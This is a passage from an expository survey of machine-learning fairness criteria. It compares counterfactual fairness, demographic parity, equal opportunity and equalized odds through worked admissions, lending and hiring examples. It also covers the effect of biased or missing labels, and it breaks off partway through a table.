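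Silva's main counterexample uses nearly the same rescaling. Its predictor reports how many standard deviations a person's test score is above or below their group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, demographic parity holds. Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair to a woman one standard deviation above the women's average depends on where she would have stood among men had she been a man. If the scores people would get as women and as men are perfectly correlated, she would also have been one standard deviation above the men's average, and her prediction would not change. If the correlation is 0.5, she would on average have been only half a standard deviation above it, and her prediction would usually change. No experiment can reveal the correlation, because nobody has both scores.

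Silva is right that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are not equivalent. But if there are no confounders, a predictor that violates demographic parity can't be counterfactually fair, so an auditor can use a parity test to rule out counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a causal model of the Berkeley case, in which women more often applied to selective departments. This result also means that a university whose departments all treat men and women alike would fail basic counterfactual fairness, because sex still influences admission through the choice of department. Someone who accepts that choice as legitimate needs a path-specific criterion.

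*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) model students whose intrinsic ability is independent of gender, but whose coursework is also affected by gender and by chance events, such as a distracting neighbour. They prove that counterfactual fairness in this model is equivalent to demographic parity *among students of equal ability*. This is stricter than overall parity, which a university could satisfy by admitting high-ability men and an equal share of women, all of low ability.

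The method ranks each student among others of the same gender and ability, then gives the student the average prediction across genders for that rank. It adjusts a finished model's predictions without needing labels. But it assumes that someone can calculate a student's ability exactly from their coursework and gender. It also assumes that ability doesn't differ between genders, which is a claim about the construct.

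### Which causal setting matches which criterion

Counterfactual fairness would be easier to test if it matched a simple rate criterion under known conditions. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes three ways a dataset can acquire a link between group and label when neither causes the true outcome to differ, and matches each to a criterion.

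**Under measurement error, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.** Suppose race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it. A counterfactually fair predictor can use only features that race doesn't influence. In this setting, those features have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions do too. The predictor therefore satisfies demographic parity, and this part of the result is sound.

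**Selection on the label matches equalized odds.** Suppose 20 in every 100 people in each of two groups have a disease. A clinic's records include everyone in group 0, but only the sick and half of the healthy in group 1, whose members are poorer and get fewer tests. A test flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both groups. In the records, it flags 24 of 100 people in group 0 (24%) and 20 of 60 in group 1 (about 33%). Demographic parity fails because of who is in the data, but equalized odds and equal opportunity both hold, so this part of the case is also sound.

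**Selection on the features matches predictive parity.** Suppose people choose a bank partly because of their group and partly because of their financial record, and repayment depends only on the record. Anthis and Veitch's proof shows that among people with the same record, group membership tells the bank nothing more about repayment. Predictive parity compares people with the same prediction, who may have different records. If customers with good records repay 80% of the time and those with excellent records 95%, the bank might approve both. If half of the approved customers in group 0 have excellent records but only 20% in group 1 do, 87.5% of those approved in group 0 will repay, compared with 83% in group 1, so the rule violates predictive parity even though it is counterfactually fair.

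The third match therefore holds for a score that equals each person's probability of repaying, but it can fail for the yes-or-no predictions in Anthis and Veitch's definitions. Hardt and colleagues had noted that a score can lose this kind of parity when a lender applies a cut-off to it.

The converse claims, that a predictor meeting the matching criterion must be counterfactually fair, have a more general weakness because they assume *faithfulness*, which rules out effects that cancel exactly, as they do in the interview example. Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident, but a developer who adjusts a model until its selection rates are equal may be creating it on purpose, and Silva describes a similar construction in those terms. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing tools for rate criteria to enforce counterfactual fairness, but faithfulness is least safe to assume in that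 use.

The tests of these matches used census income data with a simulated group and each kind of bias added. In each test, the counterfactually fair predictor missed the matching criterion by less than half a percentage point and the other two by 8 to 82 points.

Another argument for counterfactual fairness is that it can appear to reduce accuracy only because the test data are biased. When selection into the data depended on the label, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on data without the bias (86.6% against 85.7%).

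All three settings assume that group membership doesn't affect the true outcome. If unequal schooling has made one group less able to repay, none of them applies, and Anthis and Veitch leave such cases to future work.

### Different diagrams for the same data

Causal criteria depend on a diagram, and reasonable people may draw it differently. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) tests how much a single arrow can matter by simulating two credit officers on the German Credit dataset, which classifies 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. One officer's diagram has an arrow from gender directly to credit risk, and the other's does not. Both officers fit their models to the same 700 applicants and judge the other 300, approving anyone with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

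| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Gap in selection rates | −59.4 points | −17.0 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | −56.7 points | −13.4 points |

The officers disagreed on 65 of the 300 applicants. Accuracy did not show which diagram was better, because each model had about a 56% chance of ranking a random good risk above a random bad one, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

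The officers also disagreed about the effect of gender. When Álvarez set everyone's gender to female and then to male, the approval rate in the first model was 45 points lower for women, while in the second it was about 10 points higher. In a further test, both officers drew the same arrow but gave it different strengths, each within the margin of error of the same estimate. Their conclusions differed enough to count as a disagreement under one of Álvarez's measures of distance but not under another.

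The officers are computer models that predict weakly, so they may exaggerate how much one causal arrow matters. The different gaps in selection rates also come from different decisions. Given one fixed list of decisions, two auditors with opposing causal views would calculate the same selection rates. They would disagree only about what caused the gap, and demographic parity does not depend on the cause.

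Álvarez regards competing diagrams as worldviews that analysts should compare openly instead of merging into one. This keeps the disagreement visible, but an institution still has to choose a diagram before it can apply a causal criterion.

### Whether race can be a cause

Some critics argue that statements about the effect of race have no clear meaning. They cite the statistician Paul Holland's slogan, "no causation without manipulation". A researcher can assign people to take a drug or a placebo, but can't assign them a race.

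Anthis and Veitch illustrate the difficulty with Bob, a hypothetical black defendant whom a court has rated high risk. To say how the court would have rated him had he been white, an analyst must decide what else would have been different. Bob might have been born to white parents, or his parents might have been born to white parents. He might have grown up in the same mostly black neighbourhood or in a mostly white one. Each version could give a different risk score, and Anthis and Veitch know of no established way to choose between them.

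One reply is to study perceived race, which researchers can manipulate by, for example, changing the name on a job application or hiding a person's appearance. This gives a clear meaning to the direct effect of race on a decision. It doesn't help with indirect effects, because changing the name on an application doesn't change the school the applicant attended.

Silva thinks particular aspects of race can have effects even if no single intervention could change all of them. He therefore rejects critics' conclusion that race, being made up of many things, can't be a cause in any meaningful sense. His reply defends causal claims that name the aspect they are about. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form is still vague, because it depends on what would have happened had the person's race been different in every respect.

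### Causally fair policies that help nobody

Even when people agree on the causal diagram, causal criteria can lead to bad results. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 applicants to a university that sees only each applicant's race and test score. In the model, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and test scores. The people judging the policy all want more graduates, but they differ in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting students from the underrepresented group.

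The researchers worked out the best policy under each of several causal criteria. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class, so anyone who values both would have preferred it. The researchers also prove that, under mild conditions, this is true of most of the criteria they studied for almost every possible population.

Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, requiring the university to admit everyone by lottery. Suppose scores are either high or low, and the university admits 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers in both groups. Take a high scorer in group 0 who, as a member of group 1, would have had a 70% chance of a high score and a 30% chance of a low one. Their chance of admission would then have been 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% instead of 60%, so the policy is unfair to group 1.

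The university could raise the admission rate for high scorers in group 1 to 77%, which would bring the counterfactual chance back to 60%. But those high scorers would then have a higher chance than anyone in group 0, so changing their group would lower their chance. The same problem arises for whoever has the highest chance of admission, until everyone has the same chance.

The same happened with a path-specific criterion that forbade only the path from race through opportunities to test scores, even though the university might reasonably accept race's influence through preparation.

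The lottery result has exceptions. The university may use any feature that race doesn't influence, though in this model that could mean admitting people by age alone. If belonging to group 1 lowered every score by exactly 50 points, the university could set thresholds 50 points apart. And if it could calculate ability exactly from the application, as Generali Lince and colleagues assume, it could admit students on ability. The lottery arises because the university can't tell what score an applicant would have had if their race were different. Nilforoshan and colleagues think this uncertainty is normal.

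Someone who believes that race should never influence a decision could accept fewer graduates and less diversity to uphold that principle. Those outcomes are a stronger objection if someone supports causal criteria because they expect them to help disadvantaged groups.

The problem also bears on the choice between rate criteria, because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds. They also show that every policy that avoids the problem uses a single threshold within each group. A university can meet demographic parity or equal opportunity with such thresholds, so either criterion can be compatible with an efficient policy, but it can rarely meet equalized odds with them while also filling the available places.

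Nilforoshan and colleagues would use causal reasoning to predict what each admissions policy would do, instead of using it to rule policies out. The university would state how much it values diversity and choose the policy with the best expected results. This approach requires estimates of who would graduate if admitted, and agreement on how many graduates to give up for a more diverse class.

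## Whether the groups differ in the quality that matters

People who agree that a model should be accurate can still disagree about whether it should select from two groups at equal rates, often because they disagree about whether the groups are equally able. If the groups are equally able, a large gap in selection rates suggests a mistake, but an accurate model will produce a gap if their abilities differ. Decision makers can rarely observe ability directly, so they have to make an assumption about whether the groups differ.

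### Two assumptions about the construct

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, named two common assumptions. Their versions concern people's characteristics in general, such as intelligence or grit, and allow a small tolerance. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, turned them into exact statements about the outcome a model predicts:

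- "We're all equal": the construct Y′ is independent of the sensitive attribute A.
- "What you see is what you get": the label equals the construct, so Y = Y′.

"We're all equal" is a claim about the groups, and "what you see is what you get" is a claim about the records, so either can be true without the other. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of a university that wants students who will succeed but trains its model on whether past students graduated within six years. Some students succeed but take longer to graduate, and such students may be more common in one group for socioeconomic reasons.

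The table shows four invented cases, with 100 students in each group. Everyone who graduates within six years counts as successful.

| Which assumption holds | Successful students (group 0, group 1) | Graduates within six years (group 0, group 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |
| Only "we're all equal" | 70, 70 | 70, 50 |
| Only "what you see is what you get" | 70, 50 | 70, 50 |
| Neither | 70, 55 | 70, 50 |

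**Both hold.** A model that predicts success perfectly satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, so the criteria don't conflict.

**Only "we're all equal" holds.** A perfect predictor of success selects 70 students from each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But 20 of the 70 from group 1 are late graduates, who are recorded as failures. Judged by these records, the predictor's false positive rate appears to be 40% (20 out of 50) in group 1 and zero in group 0, so it fails a test for equalized odds even though all its predictions are correct.

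When only "what you see is what you get" holds, the perfect predictor selects 70 students from one group and 50 from the other. This satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

**Neither holds.** The perfect predictor selects 70 students from one group and 55 from the other, and fails both tests. Friedler and colleagues point out that decision makers can then discriminate against either group. Equalizing the rates is unfair to the group that really is more able, while relying on the records is unfair to the group whose ability they understate.

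If the groups' labels differ, then, at least one of the two assumptions must be false, but the labels don't show which.

### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz compare fairness criteria by asking whether they prevent *disparity amplification*. For yes-or-no predictions, a model amplifies disparity if

|q₀ − q₁| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1)|.

If groups differ in the quality that matters, that difference can justify an equally large difference in selection rates, but not a larger one. If 70% of one group and 55% of the other would succeed, a model whose selection rates differ by more than 15 percentage points amplifies the disparity.

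On their account, an assumption supports a criterion if it implies that no model satisfying the criterion can amplify disparity and that every model that predicts the construct perfectly satisfies the criterion. A criterion that fails the first condition is too lenient, and one that fails the second is too strict.

Demographic parity passes the leniency check without any assumption, because its selection gap is zero and so can't be larger than the gap in the construct. It needs the "We're all equal" assumption only to pass the strictness check, since a perfect predictor selects groups at equal rates if they are equally able. Under that assumption, parity is also the only way to avoid amplification, because any selection gap is larger than a construct gap of zero. If the groups do differ, parity rules out the perfect predictor and so limits how accurate a model can be.

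Under equalized odds, as shown earlier, the selection gap is the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it is never larger than the gap in base rates. If "what you see is what you get" holds, the gap in base rates is also the gap in the construct, so the model can't amplify it. A perfect predictor makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds.

With biased labels, the gap in base rates may be larger than the gap in the construct. Suppose only "we're all equal" holds and a model perfectly predicts who will graduate within six years. The model selects 70 students from group 0 and 50 from group 1. It satisfies equalized odds for the label but turns a construct gap of zero into a selection gap of 20 points. If biased labels instead understate the real difference between the groups, equalized odds still prevents amplification.

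*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) also traces disputes over fairness measures to unstated moral and empirical assumptions. But according to Yeom and Tschantz, Binns matches "what you see is what you get" with *calibration*, which requires, for example, that 60% of the people in each group who score 0.6 have a positive label. They object that applying a cut-off to calibrated scores can create a huge gap between groups. Suppose half of each group would succeed. A model gives everyone in group 0 a score of 0.50. It gives 98% of group 1 a score of 0.51 and the other 2%, who would all fail, a score of 0. The scores are calibrated, but a cut-off between 0.50 and 0.51 admits almost all of group 1 and nobody from group 0.

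A model can avoid disparity amplification and still be plainly unfair. If half of each group would succeed, it could select everyone in group 0 who would succeed and everyone in group 1 who would fail. The definition also depends only on the size of the disparity, so if 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 would succeed, a model that selects 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 does not count as amplifying it.

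Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that amplification may sometimes be fair, for example when it benefits an oppressed group and helps correct a historical wrong. They also note that some goals, such as adequate representation of a group, don't depend on any quality of individuals. They treat amplification as a reason to investigate a model, not as proof that it is unfair.

### How far the results apply to equal opportunity

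Only half of Yeom and Tschantz's theorem about equalized odds holds for equal opportunity alone. When the labels are accurate, a perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity, but a model that satisfies equal opportunity can still amplify disparity because the criterion doesn't limit false positives.

The employer in the earlier example hired every qualified applicant, and also hired unqualified relatives of its staff. Nearly all the relatives came from one group, so if the groups were equally qualified, the employer amplified the disparity.

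A lender that chooses its thresholds for profit has less reason to do this. In the earlier lending example, the unconstrained lender amplified a 20-point gap in repayment rates into a 26-point gap in approval rates. Equal opportunity reduced the approval gap to 8 points, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent amplification in other cases.

When the records miss some successes, equal opportunity has an advantage over equalized odds. In all four university cases, a perfect predictor of success selects everyone who graduates within six years, so its recorded true positive rate is 100% in both groups and it satisfies equal opportunity however many late graduates the records miss. This works only because the errors go in one direction. If the records also counted some failures as successes, the perfect predictor would reject those people and its recorded true positive rate would fall.

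In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove a related result for models that make mistakes. They assume that the groups have equal true base rates and the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and is equally accurate for both, but the training data are biased against group 1.

For example, suppose the best rule selects 50 of 100 people in each group. In each group, 40 of the 50 selected people are qualified, and the rule misses another 10 qualified people. Now suppose the records mislabel a random half of the qualified people in group 1 as unqualified. Only 20 of the 50 people the rule selects in that group are then labeled qualified, so a model trained just to match the labels would do best by rejecting everyone in group 1.

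Requiring equal true positive rates prevents this. The best rule is still allowed, because its recorded true positive rate is 80% in both groups (40 out of 50 in group 0 and 20 out of 25 in group 1). A model that rejects all of group 1 has a true positive rate of zero there, so it could satisfy the criterion only by also rejecting every qualified person in group 0. Equalized odds would exclude the best rule, because the rule's recorded false positive rate is 20% in group 0 and 40% in group 1.

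Demographic parity also allows the best rule in this example, but it would not if half of the qualified people in group 1 were missing from the data instead of mislabelled. The data would then contain 75 people from group 1, and the best rule would select 30 of them, or 40%, compared with 50% of group 0. The rule's true positive rates would still be equal across the two groups.

The result holds only if the labels aren't too noisy and group 0 is large enough. In the mislabelling example, if group 0 were less than a third the size of group 1, rejecting everyone in both groups would match the labels better than the best rule does. The errors must also fall randomly on qualified people, which they wouldn't if an examiner underrated only the borderline candidates in one group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023), which derives the same result using thresholds,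 calls Blum and Stangl's data distribution "stylized".

"We're all equal" can therefore support equal opportunity as well as demographic parity, if the label errors are of the right kind. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (2024) describes measures of equal opportunity as common ground between the two assumptions. Blum and Stangl's result gives that description some support, but equal opportunity sets no limit on the selection gap, so it isn't a compromise in the sense of allowing only a moderate one.

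### An assumption in between

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in practice. They propose an intermediate one, with a parameter α between 0 and 1:

gap in the construct = α × gap in the label.

Here α is the real gap divided by the recorded gap. In the university case where neither assumption holds, the groups differ by 15 points in success and 20 points in graduation within six years, so α = 0.75. The remaining 5 points of the recorded gap come from late graduates.

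The matching test, which they call the *α-disparity test*, requires

|q₀ − q₁| ≤ α × |p₀ − p₁|.

With α = 0.75, the university's selection rates may differ by up to 15 points. A perfect predictor of success selects 70% of one group and 55% of the other, so it just passes. If the university wrongly set α to 0, it would exclude that predictor and lose some accuracy. If it wrongly set α to 1, it would allow a gap of 20 points, 5 more than the real difference.

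Setting α to 0 gives demographic parity. Setting it to 1 gives a weaker test than equalized odds. Every model that satisfies equalized odds passes it, but so does a university that admits 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 by lottery. Some useful models still fail. The unconstrained lender would fail at every value of α because its approval gap was larger than the gap in repayment.

The intermediate assumption leaves out cases where the records understate the difference between groups. If 70% of each group graduated within six years but 80% of group 1 eventually succeeded, the real gap would be 10 points and the recorded gap would be zero, so no value of α would fit. The assumption also ignores the direction of the gap, as does the definition of disparity amplification.

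Yeom and Tschantz suggest choosing α through "social research and public dialogue". Research is the better way to estimate how much of the recorded gap is real. Public discussion can help people decide which construct matters and whether it is worse to set α too high or too low.

### Three meanings of "no inherent link"

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second interpretation of "we're all equal". In this interpretation, the groups may differ, but decision makers should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They use one name for both interpretations because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues separate them because anyone making a moral argument for parity has to explain where the difference comes from.

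Someone who says that group membership has no inherent link to ability could mean any of three things:

- *Equal potential*: the groups are born with the same potential.
- *Equal ability now*: the groups have the same abilities when the decision maker chooses between them.
- *Equality without injustice*: the groups would have the same abilities in a just society.

Suppose 70 of 100 people in each group are born with the potential to succeed at university, but bad schools prevent 15 of those in group 1 from developing it. Another 5 succeed but graduate late. These numbers are from the case where neither of Friedler's assumptions holds. The groups have equal potential but unequal current ability. If the difference in schools is unjust and nothing else separates the groups, equality without injustice also holds.

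Of the three claims, only equal present ability supports demographic parity on factual grounds alone. If it is true, a perfect predictor selects both groups at the same rate. Experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* fit this pattern. When the only bias was in how the data measured people, enforcing demographic parity improved every group fairness measure tested. When the bias was historical, improving one measure worsened others and reduced accuracy.

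Two groups can have equal potential, or be groups that would have been equal without injustice, and still differ in ability today. Either claim supports parity only if we also assume that this decision maker should make up for what happened earlier. If the university admits 70 people from each group, at least 15 of those from group 1 will not succeed unless the university gives them the help their schools didn't. Someone who wants the university to correct for bad schools may accept that, but they can't say that the accurate model was wrong.

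*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that predictions should describe the world accurately, including its injustices, and that the rule for distributing benefits should correct those injustices. One of its examples is an employment service. If women are less likely than men to find work, the service needs predictions that show this before it can direct more help to women. On this view, if two groups would be equal without injustice, that could justify selecting them at equal rates, but not adjusting the predictions to hide a real difference.

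Having equal potential is also different from being equal in the absence of injustice. Hertweck and colleagues describe a genetic disease that is more common in one population because of who its founders were. The groups are born with unequal potential for good health, but a just health service might reduce the difference in health by spending more on the affected group. Conversely, groups with equal potential could end up with different abilities without any injustice, as in the earlier example of bedtime stories.

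Sometimes all three claims are implausible. Yeom and Tschantz mention predicting physical strength, where requiring parity between men and women could make a model too inaccurate to be useful. A defender of parity would then need a different argument, such as the value of representation.

"No inherent link" can also mean that group membership has no causal effect on ability. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) connects this to "we're all equal", arguing that if the sensitive attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome, the two are statistically independent. That is true only if the two have no common cause. In the earlier scholarship example, region influenced both religion and the chance of an award. If southern schools were also better, the religious groups would differ in ability even though religion had no effect on it. So showing that group membership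 doesn't cause the outcome isn't enough to justify expecting equal rates.

Whether "we're all equal" is true also depends on the construct the decision maker chooses. Friedler and colleagues describe one university that selects on ability at the time of admission, another that selects on potential at birth, and a third that aims to be a social equalizer and considers what applicants would be like with equal class backgrounds. The university with bad schools in its area could make "we're all equal" true by choosing potential as its construct. A perfect model would then select 70 people from each group, but it would be predicting potential rather than graduation.

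### What evidence could settle the question

In three of the four university cases, 70 students in group 0 and 50 in group 1 graduate within six years. Collecting more records of the same kind would measure those rates more precisely but wouldn't show which case is real. A better model wouldn't help either, since it could predict the label perfectly in all three. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* describes the same problem with rearrest. If one group has more rearrests, the data look the same whether its members commit more crimes or the police are more likely to arrest them.

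*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) emphasizes that, in Friedler's framework, the construct is unknowable and analysts have to make assumptions about it. Some assumptions are still more reasonable than others, and the university could gather evidence about them by following its students for longer than six years. If another 20 students in group 1 eventually graduated and none in group 0 did, this would support "we're all equal". If only another 5 in group 1 did, and still none in group 0, most of the recorded gap would be real.

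The useful evidence comes from a source that doesn't share the label's errors, and it differs by field:

- In lending, credit records cover loans from formal institutions. Immigrant communities have historically borrowed more from informal lenders, so records of those loans could reveal repayments that the usual data miss.
- In testing, researchers can check whether individual questions work differently for different groups. Friedler and colleagues cite a study that found this for African-American test takers on the verbal part of the SAT, a US university admissions test.
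- In criminal justice, researchers can compare arrests with other estimates of offending. Blum and Stangl cite evidence that, for some alleged crimes, arrest rates differ greatly between groups although the crimes occur at similar rates.

The SAT finding is evidence that the scores are biased, which counts against "what you see is what you get". It doesn't show that the groups are equally able, because biased scores can also exaggerate a real difference. The evidence on crime does support "we're all equal", but only for the crimes it covers, since groups that commit one offence at the same rate may commit another at different rates.

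The evidence also has to be about the people the model will score. Two groups can be equally able in the whole population but differ among applicants, for example if only the strongest members of one group apply. A survey of offending among all adults may be weak evidence about people who have been arrested, because police decisions affect who gets arrested.

The claim that the groups would have equal abilities in a just society is harder to test, because nobody can observe that society. Research might show that bad schools account for the 15-point difference in success, but it can't establish whether the difference in schools is unjust or whether the university should be the one to correct for it.

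## Whether the recorded labels can be trusted

An auditor testing for equal opportunity has to rely on the labels in an institution's records, which can have three problems. They may contain errors that are more common in one group, for instance because a biased examiner failed good candidates. They may accurately record the wrong thing, such as the cost of a patient's care when the decision maker wants to know how ill the patient is. Or they may be missing for the people the institution turned away.

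These failures can overlap. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) gives the example of promotions as a stand-in for job skills. A promotion isn't the same as skill, and the managers who award promotions may also favour one group. The "what you see is what you get" assumption can therefore be false for more than one reason, and the effect on a measured gap in true positive rates depends on the reason.

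### Random errors

Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group 1 are qualified. A model selects 40 of the 50 qualified people and 5 of the 50 unqualified ones, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. Now suppose the records wrongly list a random sample of 20 qualified people as unqualified. On average, the model selected 16 of these 20 and rejected 4.

The records now list 30 people as qualified, and the model selected 24 of them, which is still 80%. It also selected 21 of the 70 people listed as unqualified, so the false positive rate appears to be 30%.

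More generally, let p′ be the share of a group that is truly qualified, and v the chance that the records miss a qualified person, whatever the model predicted. Then

measured TPR = (1 − v) × p′ × TPR / [(1 − v) × p′] = TPR,

measured FPR = [(1 − p′) × FPR + v × p′ × TPR] / [(1 − p′) + v × p′].

The label errors remove the same proportion of qualified people from the numerator and denominator of the true positive rate, so the measured rate is still correct. The measured false positive rate is too high for any useful model because it is a weighted average of the real false and true positive rates. If the model's real error rates are the same in group 0, where the labels are accurate, a test for equal opportunity correctly shows no gap, but a test for equalized odds shows a 20-point gap in false positive rates that doesn't exist.

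The effect on the measured rates depends on the direction of the errors. If the records instead list a random 10 of the 50 unqualified people as qualified, the model will have selected one of those 10 on average. The measured true positive rate falls to 68% (41 of 60), while the false positive rate stays at 10% (4 of 40).

Recording unqualified people as qualified can create a gap in measured true positive rates even when the error is equally common in both groups. Suppose half of group 0 and a fifth of group 1 are qualified, and the model selects 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups. If the records count a tenth of the unqualified people in each group as qualified, the measured true positive rates are 74% in group 0 and 60% in group 1. The rate is lower in group 1 because it has fewer qualified people, so those wrongly recorded as qualified make up a larger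 share of everyone recorded as qualified.

An auditor can correct for this. If w is the chance that the records count an unqualified person as qualified, then within each group

TPR = [P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 1) − w × q] / (p − w),

where p and q are the recorded base rate and the selection rate. For group 1, this gives (16.8% − 2.4%) / (28% − 10%) = 80%. The formula doesn't contain v, so the auditor doesn't need to know how many qualified people the records miss. But w has to come from outside the records, for example from rechecking a random sample of cases.

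The correction works only if the chance of a label error depends solely on a person's true label and group. *How to be fair?* (2024) defines label bias this way and proves that the chance of a positive recorded label is then linearly related to the chance of a positive true label.

### Errors that follow the model's features

Errors can also depend on features that the model uses. An examiner might underrate candidates from one school, and the model might mark down the same school. The table uses the first example again, in which the records miss 20 of the 50 qualified people, and varies only which 20 they miss. The real rates are 80% and 10% throughout.

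| Qualified people the records miss | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 selected, 4 rejected (random) | 24 of 30 = 80% | 21 of 70 = 30% |
| 10 selected, 10 rejected | 30 of 30 = 100% | 15 of 70 ≈ 21% |
| 20 selected, none rejected | 20 of 30 ≈ 67% | 25 of 70 ≈ 36% |

When the records miss all 10 of the qualified people the model rejected, nobody is left on file to show that the model made a mistake. If its true positive rate in group 0 is 100%, a real gap of 20 points disappears from the test. In general,

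measured TPR = TPR × (1 − vₛ) / (1 − v),

where vₛ is the share of selected qualified people whom the records miss. The measured rate is too high when errors are rarer among selected people than among qualified people as a whole. The extreme case is a model that copies a biased panel perfectly, which has no false negatives when the panel's decisions are the labels.

According to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), researchers may have neglected label bias because they often assume that stand-in labels differ from the true ones only by random noise. That assumption is especially doubtful for a model trained on those labels, because it learns any pattern in the errors.

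### What label errors do to a trained model

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (July 2025) measured how much damage such training does in a controlled experiment. The researchers used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. They changed a random share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data but left the test labels alone. They measured the gap in true positive rates, averaged over ten runs. The table gives some results, with gaps in percentage points.

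| Dataset and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | All changed | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest images, men and women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 0.998 |
| Adult (income), men and women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Folktables (employment), white and other | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), white and black | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

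The last column gives the chance that a classifier using only the other features can tell a random member of one group from a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. A model can learn to reject one group's members in particular if the features reveal the group, but otherwise it becomes less likely to accept anyone. On Folktables the true positive rate fell in both groups, so the small gap there doesn't mean the errors did little harm.

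Leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data mattered less than mislabelling its members. Removing the group entirely made no statistically significant difference in five of eight comparisons. In six of the eight, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it with 20% of its positive labels changed, although only one of those differences was clearly larger than its standard deviation.

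If the original labels are correct, these are gaps in the model's real performance. Because the changes were random, the derivation above implies that an auditor whose test labels contained the same errors would have found about the same gaps, except when all the positive labels changed, since the records would then show no qualified people in the group.

Requiring equal opportunity during training can sometimes undo the damage, as the earlier result from Blum and Stangl shows. Under their assumptions, if group 1 is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about less than a quarter of people, the requirement recovers that rule as long as the records capture at least some of group 1's qualified people.

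They compared this with reweighting, which counts group 1's positive labels more heavily until the two groups' base rates match. Reweighting can correct random mislabelling, but it can fail if people are also missing from the data. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, which in group 1 is 30 of 120 people. The data leave out 60 of the 90 unqualified people and label half of the qualified people as unqualified. The recorded base rate is then 15 out of 60, still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. But because half of the qualified people in group 1 have negative labels, accepting them matches the recorded labels no more often than rejecting them. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule here. The example also shows that labels can be wrong even when the recorded base rates are equal.

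### Measuring label bias with fictitious applicants

Researchers can estimate the size of label bias if they know that the groups are equally qualified. In an audit study, they ensure this by sending employers fictitious resumes that are comparable except for the sensitive attribute. A difference in callbacks (invitations to interview) is then evidence of discrimination. Because "we're all equal" holds by design, researchers can compare selection rates without needing a label for who deserved an interview.

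*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier audit study of age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 resumes to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Younger applicants received callbacks 19% of the time and older applicants 14%. Sariola and colleagues applied a common fix, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate, and then trained classifiers to predict callbacks. Each classifier selected 16% of the applicants in the test data.

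Under the original test labels, one classifier seemed to slightly favour older applicants, whose false positive rate was 3.1 percentage points higher. The researchers then repaired the test labels. They estimated how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback, and used the estimates to move callbacks from younger applicants to older ones until the two groups' callback rates were equal. Under the repaired labels, the false positive rate was instead 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. For a neural network trained with the same fix, it was 9.5 points higher. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the first classifier's gap to 1.7 points but made its ranking slightly less accurate.

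The study measured false positive rates, which even random omissions distort, so it doesn't show that a test for equal opportunity would have given the wrong answer. The repaired labels are also estimates, as Sariola and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. (Their printed algorithm changes the labels of the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated effect of age. Their stated aim, to change labels where age was decisive, calls for the largest.)

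In March 2026, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, proposed a way to estimate how often decisions are wrong without knowing which ones. They call the decision a person deserves, given their actions, efforts or abilities, the *desert decision*, and treat the recorded decision as an unreliable measure of it. Their method makes three main assumptions:

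- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, the deserved decision doesn't depend on the group.
- Errors go one way in each group. Decision makers never favour undeserving members of the disadvantaged group or refuse deserving members of the advantaged group.
- Some other variable helps predict what people deserve but doesn't affect how often decision makers treat them unfairly.

Resume quality could be that variable. Suppose employers call back applicants at these invented rates:

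| | Low-quality resume | High-quality resume |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 52% | 68% |
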